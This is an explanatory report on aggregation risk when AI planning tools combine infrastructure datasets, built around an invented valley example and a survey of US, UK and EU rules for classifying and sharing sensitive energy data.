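# Aggregation risk when AI planning tools combine infrastructure data

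## How combined infrastructure data can reveal what its sources do not

Aggregation risk is the chance of harm that joining datasets creates beyond the risk each dataset carries alone. Researchers who designed databases for the US military worked on the problem in the 1980s and 1990s, because a user who could see only harmless records could sometimes combine them to learn something secret. The problem now arises in energy planning, where utilities, government agencies and developers use AI software that draws on many kinds of infrastructure and environmental data. Much of the software's value lies in the connections it finds between these data, but some of those connections are weak points in the infrastructure.

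### Three maps of an invented valley

Suppose that a river valley called Ostrey has one hospital. The grid company, the pipeline company and the flood agency each publish a map.

| Map | What is on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Two lines from Mill substation to the hospital; a gas-fired backup plant next door; a third line from Mill to an unnamed industrial customer | Where the plant's gas comes from; who the customer is |
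| Pipeline | The pipe to the backup plant; an electrically driven compressor that keeps up the pressure | Which power line feeds the compressor |
| Flood | The ground that the river covers about once in 100 years | What stands on that ground |

The hospital looks safe on the grid map. If one line goes down, the other carries the load. If Mill itself fails and both lines go dead, the backup plant starts up. The pipeline map doesn't include the hospital. It shows that the plant cannot run for long without the compressor and that the compressor needs electricity, but not where that electricity comes from.

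Overlaying the two maps shows that the compressor stands exactly where the third line from Mill ends, so it is almost certainly the unnamed customer. Mill therefore supplies both the hospital's two lines and the compressor that keeps gas flowing to the backup plant. If Mill fails, the hospital's lines go dead at once. The compressor stops too, pressure in the pipe falls over the next few hours, and the plant shuts down. The flood map adds a likely cause of failure, because Mill stands on ground that floods.

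A rough calculation gives the size of the change. Say that Mill has a 1 per cent chance each year of a long failure, and that the backup plant fails on 2 per cent of the occasions when the hospital needs it. A planner with only the grid map would treat these as independent and multiply them: 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or a blackout at the hospital about once in 5,000 years. With the maps joined, the planner can see that a long failure at Mill brings the plant down as well. The blackout is then about as likely as the failure itself, once in 100 years. That is fifty times the first estimate, and none of the three maps contains an error. (Real hospitals normally keep diesel generators too. The example leaves them out.)

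### The basic terms

The compressor's need for electricity is an *interdependency*, a link by which the failure of one system disables another. Ostrey has a loop of them, since the backup plant needs gas to make power and the pipeline needs power to deliver gas. Such links extend well beyond gas. In *Enhancing the Reliability, Resilience and Adaptability of America's Electric Grid*, Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, says it studies how the grid both supports and relies on water, wastewater, communications and transport. AI has added another loop. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, while the data centres that run it need power and water.

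*Inference* means deriving a protected fact from facts one is allowed to see. If the valley's authorities wanted to keep the hospital's dependence on Mill confidential, anyone who worked it out by overlaying the maps would have made an inference.

This is an example of the *mosaic effect*, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive when combined. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined the term in its 2013 open data policy, *Memorandum for the Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies*. The definition is mostly about identifying individuals, but it also covers a threat to "some other important interest such as security", which is the part relevant to a substation. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) replaced that memorandum. It still requires an agency, before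 publishing a dataset through the federal catalogue, to consider the risk that arises when someone combines the dataset with other available information, including what other agencies have released. Hannemann (2026), in *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland Fire*, still lists the mosaic effect by name among the things an agency has to weigh.

*Aggregation risk* is narrower than the mosaic effect, which concerns what people can learn from combined data. It covers only the increase in possible harm that comes from combining the data. If everybody in Ostrey already knows that the compressor runs off the Mill substation, joining the maps adds very little risk, however well they fit together. The grid map also carries some risk by itself because it marks where the substation is, but that risk isn't aggregation risk.

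The product of the joining, whether a map, a database or an AI system, is a *combined model*.

### Where the extra information comes from

Ostrey's maps give away more together than apart, but "more" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the extra information comes from having more records of one kind. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, which is secret as a whole although each entry is harmless. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives a case much closer to infrastructure. News that one circuit in a communications network is out of service is not sensitive, but a list of every circuit that is out at a given moment may be, because it can show that the network temporarily depends on a single point. The same could happen in Ostrey if the grid company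 posted a notice whenever it took a line down for repair. A single notice would reveal almost nothing, but all of this week's notices together might show that the hospital has only one working line left.

It is hard to know how much data can be released safely. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, start from the observation that releasing a limited part of a database often poses no risk, while releasing a sufficiently large part might. According to a workshop summary in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, edited by Burns (1993), some US Army systems set the limit at five records and treated anything beyond that as secret rather than unclassified. Some of the researchers at the workshop felt that such a rule protected the wrong thing, because the real secret was whatever a reader could work out from the records.

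In other cases the extra information is a new link between records of different kinds. The names of companies and government agencies are public, but which company works for which agency may be secret. Ashby and colleagues call this *data association*, and they call the build-up of similar records *cardinal aggregation*. The match between the compressor and the third power line is a data association. It requires only two records, one from each map, so limiting how many records a person may download would not prevent it.

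No map records that the hospital would lose power in a flood. A reader has to infer it, using knowledge that is in none of the three sources: that water disables a substation, that an electric compressor stops without power, and that a gas plant needs pressure. Deleting a line from a map might not prevent the inference. If the grid company erased the third line, somebody who knew the area could still guess that the compressor takes its power from the nearest substation.

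### The aggregation problem and the inference problem

Database researchers distinguish two problems. In the *aggregation problem*, as Teresa Lunt defined it in 1989, someone has explicitly decided that a collection deserves a higher classification than any item in it. Governments make such decisions under what this field calls a compilation rule. In the *inference problem*, users work out secret information from data they may legitimately see.

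Ashby and colleagues, who quote Lunt's definition, treat inference as a vulnerability that can exist whether or not anyone has written a rule about it. They treat aggregation as a class of rules, which officials often adopt to make inference harder. Sushil Jajodia, in a paper in the volume that Burns edited, instead counts aggregation and data association as parts of the inference problem. The disagreement is mostly about words, but the survey's distinction is useful in practice because it leads people to ask what a restriction is for. Ashby and colleagues insist that people must clearly identify the fact to be protected before they make any rule about collections. For the telephone directory, they ask whether the secret is the size of the staff, the names of special employees or something else, since each answer would lead to a different rule. Motro and colleagues likewise argue that it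 should be possible to name the specific secrets in a database and control disclosure around those.

For Ostrey, "the combined map is sensitive" is too vague to act on. The protected fact would be something like "losing Mill for a day shuts down the hospital". Once somebody has written that down, they can check which records lead to it.

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave the check a simple form in 1986, which Ashby and colleagues set out. For any user, divide the data into a VISIBLE set, which the user may see, and an INVISIBLE set, which the user may not. Let KNOWN be everything the user actually knows, from earlier queries or from elsewhere. There is an inference problem when KNOWN and INVISIBLE overlap:

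KNOWN ∩ INVISIBLE ≠ ∅

In Ostrey, the three maps are VISIBLE and the hospital's dependence on Mill is INVISIBLE. A reader who has looked only at the grid map knows nothing that is INVISIBLE. After overlaying the three maps, the reader can infer the dependence, so it moves into KNOWN, and KNOWN now overlaps with INVISIBLE even though the reader never opened a restricted file. Unlike most security failures, inference doesn't require anyone to break through any protection.

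In the same workshop volume, Thomas Garvey, Lunt and Mark Stickel classify inferences about a secret by the strength of the reasoning. If the grid map named the customer at the end of the third line, a reader could strictly deduce from recorded data that Mill powers the compressor. The map doesn't name the customer, so the reader must assume that two things at the same spot are the same thing, an inference they call *abductive*. If two power lines from different substations ended near the compressor, the reader could only judge which was more likely to power it, and the inference would be *probabilistic*. Some inferences are too weak to worry about. In Jajodia's example, an aircraft's fuel load gives some information about a secret destination but may fit so many airports that it reveals little.

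The hard part is defining the set KNOWN. Denning and others kept it manageable with a *closed-world assumption*, which requires both the facts a person reasons from and the conclusion to be in the database. Ashby and colleagues accept that this fails in practice, since an adversary will also use specialist knowledge and common sense, and they conclude that no general solution to the inference problem is possible. The assumption suits infrastructure data poorly because the physical rules someone would need to work out how to cause a blackout from three maps are in standard engineering textbooks.

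Two further differences limit how much of the old work applies. It mainly concerned insiders with accounts on a system that could refuse or log their queries, whereas anyone can download Ostrey's maps and join them on their own computer. The standard protection against data association was also to keep the link in a separate, restricted table. That works for names and salaries, because an unlabelled list of salaries can't be matched to a list of names. But two accurate maps of the same valley can always be matched by their coordinates, which reveals the link between the compressor and the power line even if no organisation ever stored it.

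Catherine Meadows raised a more basic objection, and Ashby and colleagues report that some researchers regard rules on cardinal aggregation as fundamentally unsound. One weakness is that if every item stays open and only the collection is secret, people can assemble the collection piece by piece without anyone noticing. According to the survey, such rules exist anyway because organisations need to use the individual items every day. A grid company, for example, cannot treat each repair notice as a secret.

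*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, is about personal data, but it draws a distinction close to the older one between inference and aggregation in databases. It distinguishes between cases in which a model deduces something sensitive from innocuous inputs and cases in which it collects scattered public facts about a person.

### What planning AI does

*Planning AI* is AI software that uses many datasets to help choose sites, routes, grid connections or permits. Most of these tasks existed before the software, and each has its own data requirements.

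A developer siting a solar farm or a data centre stacks layers, much as in Ostrey, to find land near spare grid capacity and away from floodplains and protected habitats. Planners routing a pipeline or a power line search a similar stack for the path with the lowest total cost, counting the cost of each river crossing and steep slope. A grid-connection study simulates how a new plant would affect the existing network. In an environmental review, officials examine a project's likely effects before they approve it. Dependency modelling most closely resembles the Ostrey exercise, because the analyst represents power, gas, water and communications as one network, removes a component, and traces the failures that follow.

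The US Department of Energy both uses and funds this software. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) mentions AI for site selection, permitting and compliance reviews, and describes several systems by name. One of them, PermitAI, works on a machine-readable collection of 120,000 documents from fifty years of reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects. Users can search and summarise the collection, and the system also condenses public comments. In the terms above, PermitAI collects records of one kind. But environmental reviews commonly describe a project's route and the land and water around it, so a search across thousands of them can also reveal links between different kinds of information.

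The Advanced Infrastructure Integrity Model, also in the Department of Energy's strategy, combines several models to assess the condition of energy infrastructure and forecast maintenance and planning needs. Its developers trained it for natural gas and other pipelines and for offshore platforms, and are extending it to oil and gas wells. Adding its results to a pipeline map shows which sections are estimated to be wearing out, as well as where the pipelines run.

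Argonne's work comes closest to Ostrey because it studies infrastructure together with hazards such as floods. Argonne National Laboratory's *Infrastructure Resilience* explains that the laboratory's researchers combine infrastructure modelling with decision science and earth systems analysis to study extreme weather, supply disruptions and cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next. In November 2026, Energy Department officials said that AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Finding such weaknesses is the stated purpose of the work, so a successful combined model will contain information about some of them.

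More AI planning tools are on the way. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a national AI programme, is paying for software to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). One of its grants went to a team led by Arizona State University, which will build an AI tool for planning scenarios, meant to reduce energy instability and speed up infrastructure planning (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). Joining data that comes in different formats used to take a fair amount of labour, and AI reduces it.

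### Why planners want the joined view

In Ostrey, nobody is in a position to fix the problem. The grid company knows it has an industrial customer at the end of the third line but has no particular reason to care what that customer does. The pipeline company knows its compressor needs power and pays the bill. The flood agency drew its flood line without considering either company. The hospital's managers have two power lines and a backup plant, and could reasonably think they had done more than enough.

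Any of these organizations would find the repairs fairly obvious if it had the combined model. The pipeline company could run a second power supply to the compressor from a different substation, or fit a compressor that burns gas from the pipe. The grid company could raise Mill's equipment above flood level. The hospital could store fuel on site. These repairs differ considerably in cost, and choosing between them requires the same combined data that exposes the weakness, because a new supply from a substation that also floods would waste money.

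For planners, the separation of infrastructure maps is a defect. Even in a document about secrecy, Ashby and colleagues note that information becomes more valuable when somebody gathers it, makes it easy to reach and structures it to show relationships. Argonne National Laboratory lists communities, businesses and government agencies among those who use its analyses to assess risks and allocate resources. The Department of Energy counts "persistent data silos" and restrictions on data use among the obstacles to its own plans for AI.

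Repair also makes the combined model less sensitive. Once the compressor has a second power supply from dry ground, the overlay shows a hospital that can survive the loss of the Mill substation, and little in it needs to be kept secret. But a new power line can take years to approve and build. Until it is working, the model used to justify the line also shows that one flooded substation can shut the hospital down, and the planners, contractors and officials working on the repair all need access to that model.

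## How sensitive infrastructure data is classified and shared today

Governments mostly label infrastructure data one item at a time. An official decides whether a document, map layer or database column is sensitive and marks it accordingly. The five US schemes that matter most for energy planning differ on whether anyone can label a combined model like Ostrey's when none of its sources carries a label, and on whether a label on one source passes to whatever people build from it. Britain and the European Union rely less on labels and more on duties to consider security before publishing.

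### Energy data filed with a US regulator

The main US label for energy data is *critical energy/electric infrastructure information*, or CEII. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, introduced its CEII rules in response to the September 11, 2001, attacks. FERC (2003) created a procedure for people with a good reason to see material they could not get under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. FERC's *Order No. 833* (2016) revised the rules after Congress strengthened the protection of grid information in the FAST Act, a 2015 transport law.

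The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The label covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed critical infrastructure, provided that the information:

- gives details about the production, transport or distribution of energy;
- could be useful to someone planning an attack;
- is exempt from release under FOIA; and
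- does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

The FAST Act added a broader definition. It covers any information related to critical parts of the bulk-power system, roughly the large power stations and high-voltage lines, that FERC or the Secretary of Energy designates. State and local disclosure laws cannot force the release of this information either. The Department of Energy's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), excludes facilities used for local distribution. The two lines from Mill to Ostrey's hospital might well count as local distribution, in which case only FERC's older definition could cover them.

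A company that files a document with FERC is responsible for requesting the CEII label. It has to justify the request, propose how long the protection should last, mark the relevant pages and supply a public version with the sensitive parts removed. FERC keeps the document non-public until an official called the CEII Coordinator decides whether it meets the definition. The label lasts up to five years unless FERC renews it. Even after it expires, the document stays non-public until the Coordinator removes the label.

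The exclusion for general location makes sense for a single dataset, since anyone can see a substation from the road and a public hearing about a new one has to include where it would go. But two general locations, which the label would not cover, were enough to link Ostrey's compressor to the third power line.

One FERC requirement comes close to addressing the inference problem. A company must separate out the CEII in its filing, along with anything that "reasonably could be expected to lead to the disclosure" of it. That would cover a harmless-looking appendix that lets a reader work out the contents of a redacted page. But the duty extends only to the filing, so the company doesn't have to consider what a neighboring pipeline operator has published.

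The access procedure also treats each request separately. Simpler routes let facility owners get information about their own sites, federal employees get information for their work, and landowners near a project get detailed route sheets without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Most others must explain what they need the information for, why they cannot do without it, and whether other information they have would suffice. The coordinator weighs that need against the information's sensitivity. Once FERC has verified someone, the verification and the non-disclosure agreement hold for the rest of the calendar year. A consultant could therefore collect several CEII documents in one year, and the procedure does not require the coordinator to consider what someone could learn from them together.

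The minimum terms of the agreement do not mention derived products, but they limit use to the purpose stated in the request and allow discussion only with other authorised recipients. An engineer who obtained a substation's design for one connection study would break these terms by loading it into a general siting tool used by the whole office. These limits probably do more to keep CEII out of planning AI than the definition of CEII does.

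### Information that companies volunteer

*Protected critical infrastructure information* (PCII) is information that a company or a local government voluntarily submits to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in exchange for protection. Companies know their own weaknesses best, but may fear that anything they tell the government will be reported in the press or used in a lawsuit. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) regulation *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024) requires the submitter to certify that the information is not customarily in the public domain. Protection begins on receipt and continues unless the programme office decides that the information doesn't qualify.

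The purposes listed in the regulation include "interdependency study", which fairly describes the Ostrey exercise. Agencies need written consent from both the submitter and the programme manager to use PCII for unrelated regulatory purposes. A state security office could therefore study how gas supply depends on power, but a permitting office would probably need consent to use the same facts to decide on a solar farm. Information that nobody submits is not protected, even if it is dangerous.

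PCII has the most detailed rule on derived products. Under DHS's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Program Work Products Guide* (2012), a new product that contains sensitive material from a PCII document is a "derivative product" and needs the same protection as the original. The analyst must mark every paragraph, table or graphic that quotes or paraphrases the source, and give the source's tracking number. Material usually needs this protection when it ties a vulnerability to a named asset. In the guide's examples, a statement that two named venues lack certain barriers is PCII, but a statement that a whole sector faces a higher risk of cyberattack is not.

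If an analyst takes only an asset's name and its publicly available address or coordinates from a PCII document, the result is not a derivative product and does not carry the PCII label. The guide's example is a fictional county's list of ten facilities, including a power plant, a water treatment works and a pipeline site, with the latitude, longitude and sector of each. Some entries came from PCII collections, but the compiler gives their origin as "Other" so that readers can't tell. DHS has a good reason for concealing the source, since it wants to protect the identity of those who took part in the programme and the addresses are public anyway. Even so, the list is an unlabelled file of coordinates for infrastructure in several sectors, which someone could overlay on other data.

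CISA's *Infrastructure Data Taxonomy* gives agencies a shared vocabulary for assets, which makes it easier to merge their records. It sorts assets into up to five levels, from sector down to asset type, but none of these levels indicates how sensitive an asset is.

### Pipelines, and what the public map leaves out

US law treats pipelines as a form of transport, and the label for sensitive transport information is *sensitive security information* (SSI). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Department of Transportation apply it mainly to information that comes from security work and would harm transport security if released. People who hold a record containing SSI must mark and protect the whole record. One category in the regulations covers a kind of collection, lists of assets vital to aviation, shipping or rail, but it doesn't include pipelines. A list falls in this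 category when a federal department prepares it or a state or local agency submits it to a federal department.

A decision about the National Pipeline Mapping System, the federal map of gas transmission and hazardous-liquid pipelines, shows how officials apply the Sensitive Security Information (SSI) label. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which runs the system, wanted operators to submit more detail. After talking to the Transportation Security Administration, PHMSA (2019) identified six proposed attributes that would become SSI if it collected them, including maximum operating pressure and the locations of valves, compressor stations and gas storage fields. PHMSA dropped all six because it had not yet worked out how to protect them.

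Another of the six was whether a pipe segment could affect an especially sensitive source of drinking water. This is a link between two systems, much like the one between Ostrey's compressor and its power line. Officials can therefore label relationships as well as things, but they could label this one because someone had proposed recording it as a column in the database. They have no such opportunity when a relationship appears only after two maps are overlaid.

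PHMSA divided the other attributes between a password-protected viewer for officials and a public one. It put pipe diameter, steel grade and decade of installation in the officials' viewer, and pipe material and abandoned lines in the public one. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a safety group, wanted more data made public, while two oil industry associations wanted less and asked the agency to hide breakout tanks, which hold liquid from pipelines. PHMSA left the tanks on the public map, noting that about 45 per cent of them were already there and that commercial imagery shows their locations. It told the Trust that it had reviewed every data element "individually", a method that can miss what two elements reveal in combination.

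The 2019 list is now more useful for understanding the agency's method than for finding out what it collects. PHMSA reconsidered the plan in 2022, and a smaller set of changes took effect in January 2024. PHMSA has announced further requirements for January 2027.

The public viewer also limits how much a person can see at once. According to ArcNews, a magazine about mapping software, PHMSA reopened its data to the public in April 2007 as a compromise between security and the public's right to know. Users could view one county per session and zoom in no closer than 1:24,000, a scale at which one centimetre on the screen represents 240 metres. They can print what they see, but PHMSA's *National Pipeline Mapping System* notes that they cannot download the data.

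These limits resemble the US Army's old five-record rule and have the same weakness. Even in 2007, a user could close the viewer and reopen it on the next county. In its *National Pipeline Mapping System (NPMS) FAQs* (2020), PHMSA tells people who want the underlying data that private vendors sell pipeline data. In May 2025, PHMSA added a national view to the public viewer that lets anyone view, query and print pipeline data for the whole country, although the agency's access guidelines still describe the public as limited to one county at a time. Limiting how much data the public can see now looks like a weaker protection than leaving out certain attributes altogether.

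Officials get more data, but only for their own area. Under PHMSA's *What data may I access?*, a state emergency manager may see pipelines across the state, and a city firefighter may see those in the surrounding county. Pipeline companies see only the lines they operate. A contractor needs a sponsor with an account, and people may not share accounts. In 2019 about 8,000 federal, state and county officials had access to the restricted viewer. They could also request the data as files after signing a letter accepting the agency's data security policy. A county planner could therefore lawfully hold a file that a planning AI could read, and the letter would be one of the main limits on where the planner could send it.

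### The umbrella label for federal agencies

CEII, PCII and SSI are all categories of *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), a label President Obama created by executive order in 2010 to replace a jumble of agency markings such as "For Official Use Only". The National Archives keeps a registry of the categories, and agencies cannot create their own. They can use the label only where a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy already requires or permits protection.

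Combining unmarked maps doesn't by itself create controlled unclassified information (CUI). Someone in an agency has to find that the result fits a category in the CUI registry, perhaps as information about the vulnerability of infrastructure. A federal employee or government contractor who paraphrases CUI in a new report has to mark that report too. The rules don't cover information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor produced for it, so they would not cover most planning models that private developers build.

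### The compilation rule

Only one US scheme deals squarely with a collection whose parts are all harmless, and it belongs to the world of military and diplomatic secrets. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out a uniform system for classifying national security information. Section 1.7(e) of the order contains the compilation rule. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compiled information reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets two conditions:

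1. The association or relationship itself meets the order's standards for classification.
2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

NASA repeats both conditions in its own regulations. LegalFix's copy of *§ 1203.302* defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing unclassified items. The wording is older than the 2009 order. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the same sentence from the previous order, Executive Order 13292, when it reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

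Ostrey's overlay meets the second condition because only the combined maps show how much the hospital depends on Mill. The intelligence agency's telephone directory would meet it only if someone could name something that the full list reveals and the individual entries don't.

The first condition is much harder to meet. Under the order's general standards, the government must own, produce or control the information. An official with classification authority must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could be expected to cause. The order lists infrastructure vulnerabilities among the subjects that officials may classify, but only where they relate to national security. The rule can apply to a federal study of the power supply to a missile base, but it doesn't automatically apply to a model that a grid operator, a pipeline company or a state planning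 office has built for its own use. Courts have accepted similar mosaic reasoning when federal agencies refuse to release records, but those cases also concern information the government holds.

Some specialists think the rule is a mistake even for government secrets. A study of classification hosted by FAS includes the argument that if a compilation reveals a secret, some or all of its items should have been classified from the start, and officials should now classify those items. This argument fits infrastructure badly. The revealing items in Ostrey are a power line and a compressor, both in plain view, and the companies have ordinary reasons to publish them. FAS's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that first appeared as an article in 1992, makes the related point that because secrecy is costly, governments should classify only what they can actually keep from an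 adversary. If all the items in a compilation are public, it is fair to doubt that governments can keep the compilation secret.

Presidents revised the classification order in 1982, 1995, 2003 and 2009. The 2009 version was still in force in 2025, but anyone relying on section 1.7(e) should check that no later order has replaced it.

### Britain: think first, then presume openness

British practice relies less on marking documents. ISO 19650-5, a 2020 international standard that grew out of a British specification, sets out how the owner of a building or infrastructure project should manage digital information with security in mind. The owner begins with a sensitivity assessment, before most of the data exists. The assessment covers both the project and third parties, such as a neighbouring site whose details would appear in the project's surveys. If the owner finds that protection is needed,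 they then prepare a security strategy, a management plan and contract terms that bind the designers and builders who will handle the information.

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on physical and personnel security, promotes this approach and adds guidance on aggregated data. It advises organisations to consider what their data would reveal when combined with other available data, as well as on its own. This advice fits Ostrey's situation and comes early enough to influence what people collect. But the standard and the guidance are voluntary unless a contract or a client makes them binding. They also work best when one owner controls the project, and nobody owns the combination when three maps come from three organisations.

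Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, starts from the opposite presumption. Under its Data Best Practice guidance, which applies to network companies through their licences, energy data is "presumed open". A company that wants to hold a dataset back has to put it through *open data triage*, an assessment that looks for reasons against publication, such as privacy, security, commercial harm or harm to consumers. The dataset then falls into one of four classes:

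- *Open* data is free for anyone to use and pass on.
- *Public* data is available to everyone, with some conditions on use.
- *Shared* data goes to a limited group.
- *Closed* data stays inside the organisation.

If triage reveals a problem, the company is supposed to look for a change that solves it while keeping as much useful detail as possible.

This reverses the burden at FERC, the US regulator, where an outsider must show a need to see CEII. In Britain, the network company must show a reason to withhold data. The scope of each decision is much the same, however, because one company assesses one dataset using what it happens to know. A careful triager could overlay the local pipeline and flood maps, but that is up to the triager, and no one is responsible for assessing the three maps together.

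### The European Union: a duty to find dependencies and a duty to publish capacity

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 applies to organisations rather than documents. EU member states had until July 17, 2026 to identify the operators whose services are essential in energy, transport, water, health and other sectors. Those operators must then assess their risks, including how far they and other sectors depend on each other, which is the kind of interdependency that Ostrey's maps show. The directive limits the exchange of confidential information between authorities to what is necessary and proportionate, but it creates no EU-wide label for the assessments, so their confidentiality depends largely on national rules.

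Under Germany's *KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the interior ministry sets thresholds for what counts as a critical site, normally at 500,000 people served, taking into account how much other sectors depend on the site. Operators must register each site's location and the area it serves with the federal civil protection office, which will therefore hold a national list of critical sites across many sectors. The act denies access to the government's files on how it drew up the ordinances that define critical services and set the thresholds. When authorities exchange information, the sender and the recipient must agree on how to keep it confidential. Under the act, the government's resilience strategy will also include "considerations" on transparency duties for critical infrastructure, which leaves open how much operators should publish.

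Since a 2024 reform, EU electricity law has instead required the companies that run local grids to publish, in fine geographical detail and at least every three months, how much capacity they have for new connections. Developers had long complained that they had to apply and wait to find out whether the grid had room for a site. The companies must publish "while respecting public security", but the provision includes no test for when a capacity figure threatens security and no instruction to consider the figure together with other maps. Each company has to make that judgment itself, under the supervision of its national regulator.

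### Ostrey's joined map under each scheme

| Scheme | Who decides | What carries the label | Does it cover combinations? | Does the label follow data into derived products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEII (US) | FERC's coordinator, usually at the filer's request; the Energy Secretary can also designate | Information that FERC or another federal agency holds | Partly: filers must separate out information that could lead to CEII | No express rule; the non-disclosure agreement limits use to the stated purpose |
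| PCII (US) | DHS programme office, after a voluntary submission | The submission | Only if a submission supplied part of the content | Yes, except for names and public locations |
| SSI (US) | TSA and the Department of Transportation | Records, or attributes in a database | Some lists of vital transport assets | Yes, for any record that contains SSI |
| CUI (US) | Federal agencies, using the registry | Federal information and work done for agencies | Only if the result fits a listed category | Yes |
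| Compilation rule (US) | Federal officials with classification authority | The compilation | Yes, under two conditions | Yes |
| ISO 19650-5 and NPSA guidance (UK) | The project owner | No fixed label; plans and contract terms | Yes, as advice | Through contracts |
| Ofgem triage (GB) | The network company | Each dataset, in one of four classes | At the triager's discretion | Depends on the terms of release |
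| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU) | Member states | Operators, not data | Operators must assess dependencies | Left to national rules |
| Grid capacity duty (EU) | Grid companies and national regulators | Nothing | No explicit test | No |

Suppose Ostrey is in the United States, and a solar developer downloads the three maps and asks a planning AI to combine them. The pipeline map would have to come from the company, since the federal one omits compressor stations. The combined map carries no label. The developer has filed nothing with FERC, volunteered nothing to DHS and done no work for a federal agency. The map meets the second condition of the compilation rule, but the government doesn't control it, and a blackout at one valley hospital would be hard to describe as damage to national security.

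If the developer filed the same map with FERC, it would have a reasonable case for CEII treatment, because the overlay shows a vulnerability and not just the locations of infrastructure. The case would be weakest on whether a map made entirely from public sources is exempt from FOIA.

Suppose a pipeline company had voluntarily told DHS which power line feeds its compressor. A state analyst who used that submission to map the link would have to mark the map as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) and could show it only to authorised users who need it for homeland security work. A colleague who worked out the same link from public maps could circulate the resulting map freely, even if the two maps were identical.

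In Britain, three separate publishers would have decided whether to release their data before the developer arrived. The grid company's triager would see that the hospital has two lines and a backup plant, which looks reassuring and gives little reason to close the dataset. In the EU, Mill probably serves too few people to reach a threshold like Germany's, although the German ministry can also designate individual sites. If the pipeline company counted as a critical entity, it would have to state in its risk assessment that the compressor depends on outside power. The assessment would then need protection under whatever confidentiality rules the company's country has.

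## The case for treating the combined map as sensitive

Under most of these schemes, the solar developer's combined map of Ostrey carries no label. Utilities, security officials and some legislators regard that as a gap, because they think a combined map can be sensitive even when every source is public. Since nobody can recall a map once people have downloaded it, many of them also want governments to stop publishing some of the sources.

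### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Joining infrastructure datasets reveals facts that none of them contains.
2. Some of those facts would help a person who wants to cause damage.
3. Such a person would otherwise struggle to get them.
4. Restricting the data keeps the facts from attackers at an acceptable cost to everyone else.

Few people dispute that combining data reveals new facts, which is why planners buy the software. Most also accept that some of those facts would help an attacker, but they disagree about how many. Germany's long-distance gas pipeline operators argue in FNB Gas' *KRITIS‑Dachgesetz weiterdenken* (2026) that published locations, routes, capacities and gas flows give attackers detailed pointers to vulnerable structures.

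The dispute is mostly about whether attackers would struggle without the combined data, and about the drawbacks of restricting it. Supporters of restriction need to show only that finding the facts takes skill, time or visits to the site, not that it is impossible, because each of those discourages some attackers and gives the police a chance to notice others.

Some invented figures for Ostrey show how much depends on the answers. Suppose attackers who knew about the hospital's dependence on Mill would add 2 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a blackout, and a blackout would do $50 million of damage. The expected added harm is 0.002 × $50 million, or $100,000 a year. If half of those attackers would learn of the dependence anyway, keeping the overlay secret prevents only $50,000 of that. But suppose secrecy also delays the compressor's second power supply by a year. Mill has a 1 per cent chance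 of a long failure each year, so the delay costs about 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, which is ten times the harm that secrecy prevents in a year.

People who hold this position therefore usually propose a need-to-know rule, under which the engineers who plan the second supply can still see the overlay. FNB Gas suggests giving access to the responsible authorities and to research institutions that accept secrecy conditions.

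### The mosaic theory in US courts

American courts developed the legal form of the argument, the *mosaic theory*, in disputes over intelligence records. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the CIA wanted to stop a former officer, Victor Marchetti, from publishing material about the agency without its approval. The appeals court held him to the secrecy agreement he had signed. It reasoned that the importance of one item often depends on what else the reader knows, so "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter a great deal to someone with a wider view. The judges added that courts are poorly equipped to review such classifications.

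But the court also held that the agreement could not stop Marchetti from publishing information that was unclassified or that the government had officially released. The case from which later courts took the theory therefore gave the government no control over pieces that were already public.

The image of the mosaic comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their messages by the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency refused to confirm or deny whether it had intercepted any particular person's messages, and the appeals court accepted the refusal. The court compared intelligence work in the computer age to building a mosaic, in which thousands of harmless-looking pieces together reveal how the whole operates. A lower court had thought that an answer about one of the two interception programmes at issue could do no further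 harm, because congressional inquiries had already revealed so much about it. The appeals court disagreed, which made it easier for an agency to argue that a fact still needs protection after much of the related information has become public.

Courts later applied this reasoning in two Freedom of Information Act cases. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), Morton Halperin, a former government official, asked the CIA to name the private lawyers it had hired and say what it had paid them. The agency argued that the size of a legal bill could give clues to the scale or timing of a covert operation. The appeals court agreed and compared each such detail to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle.

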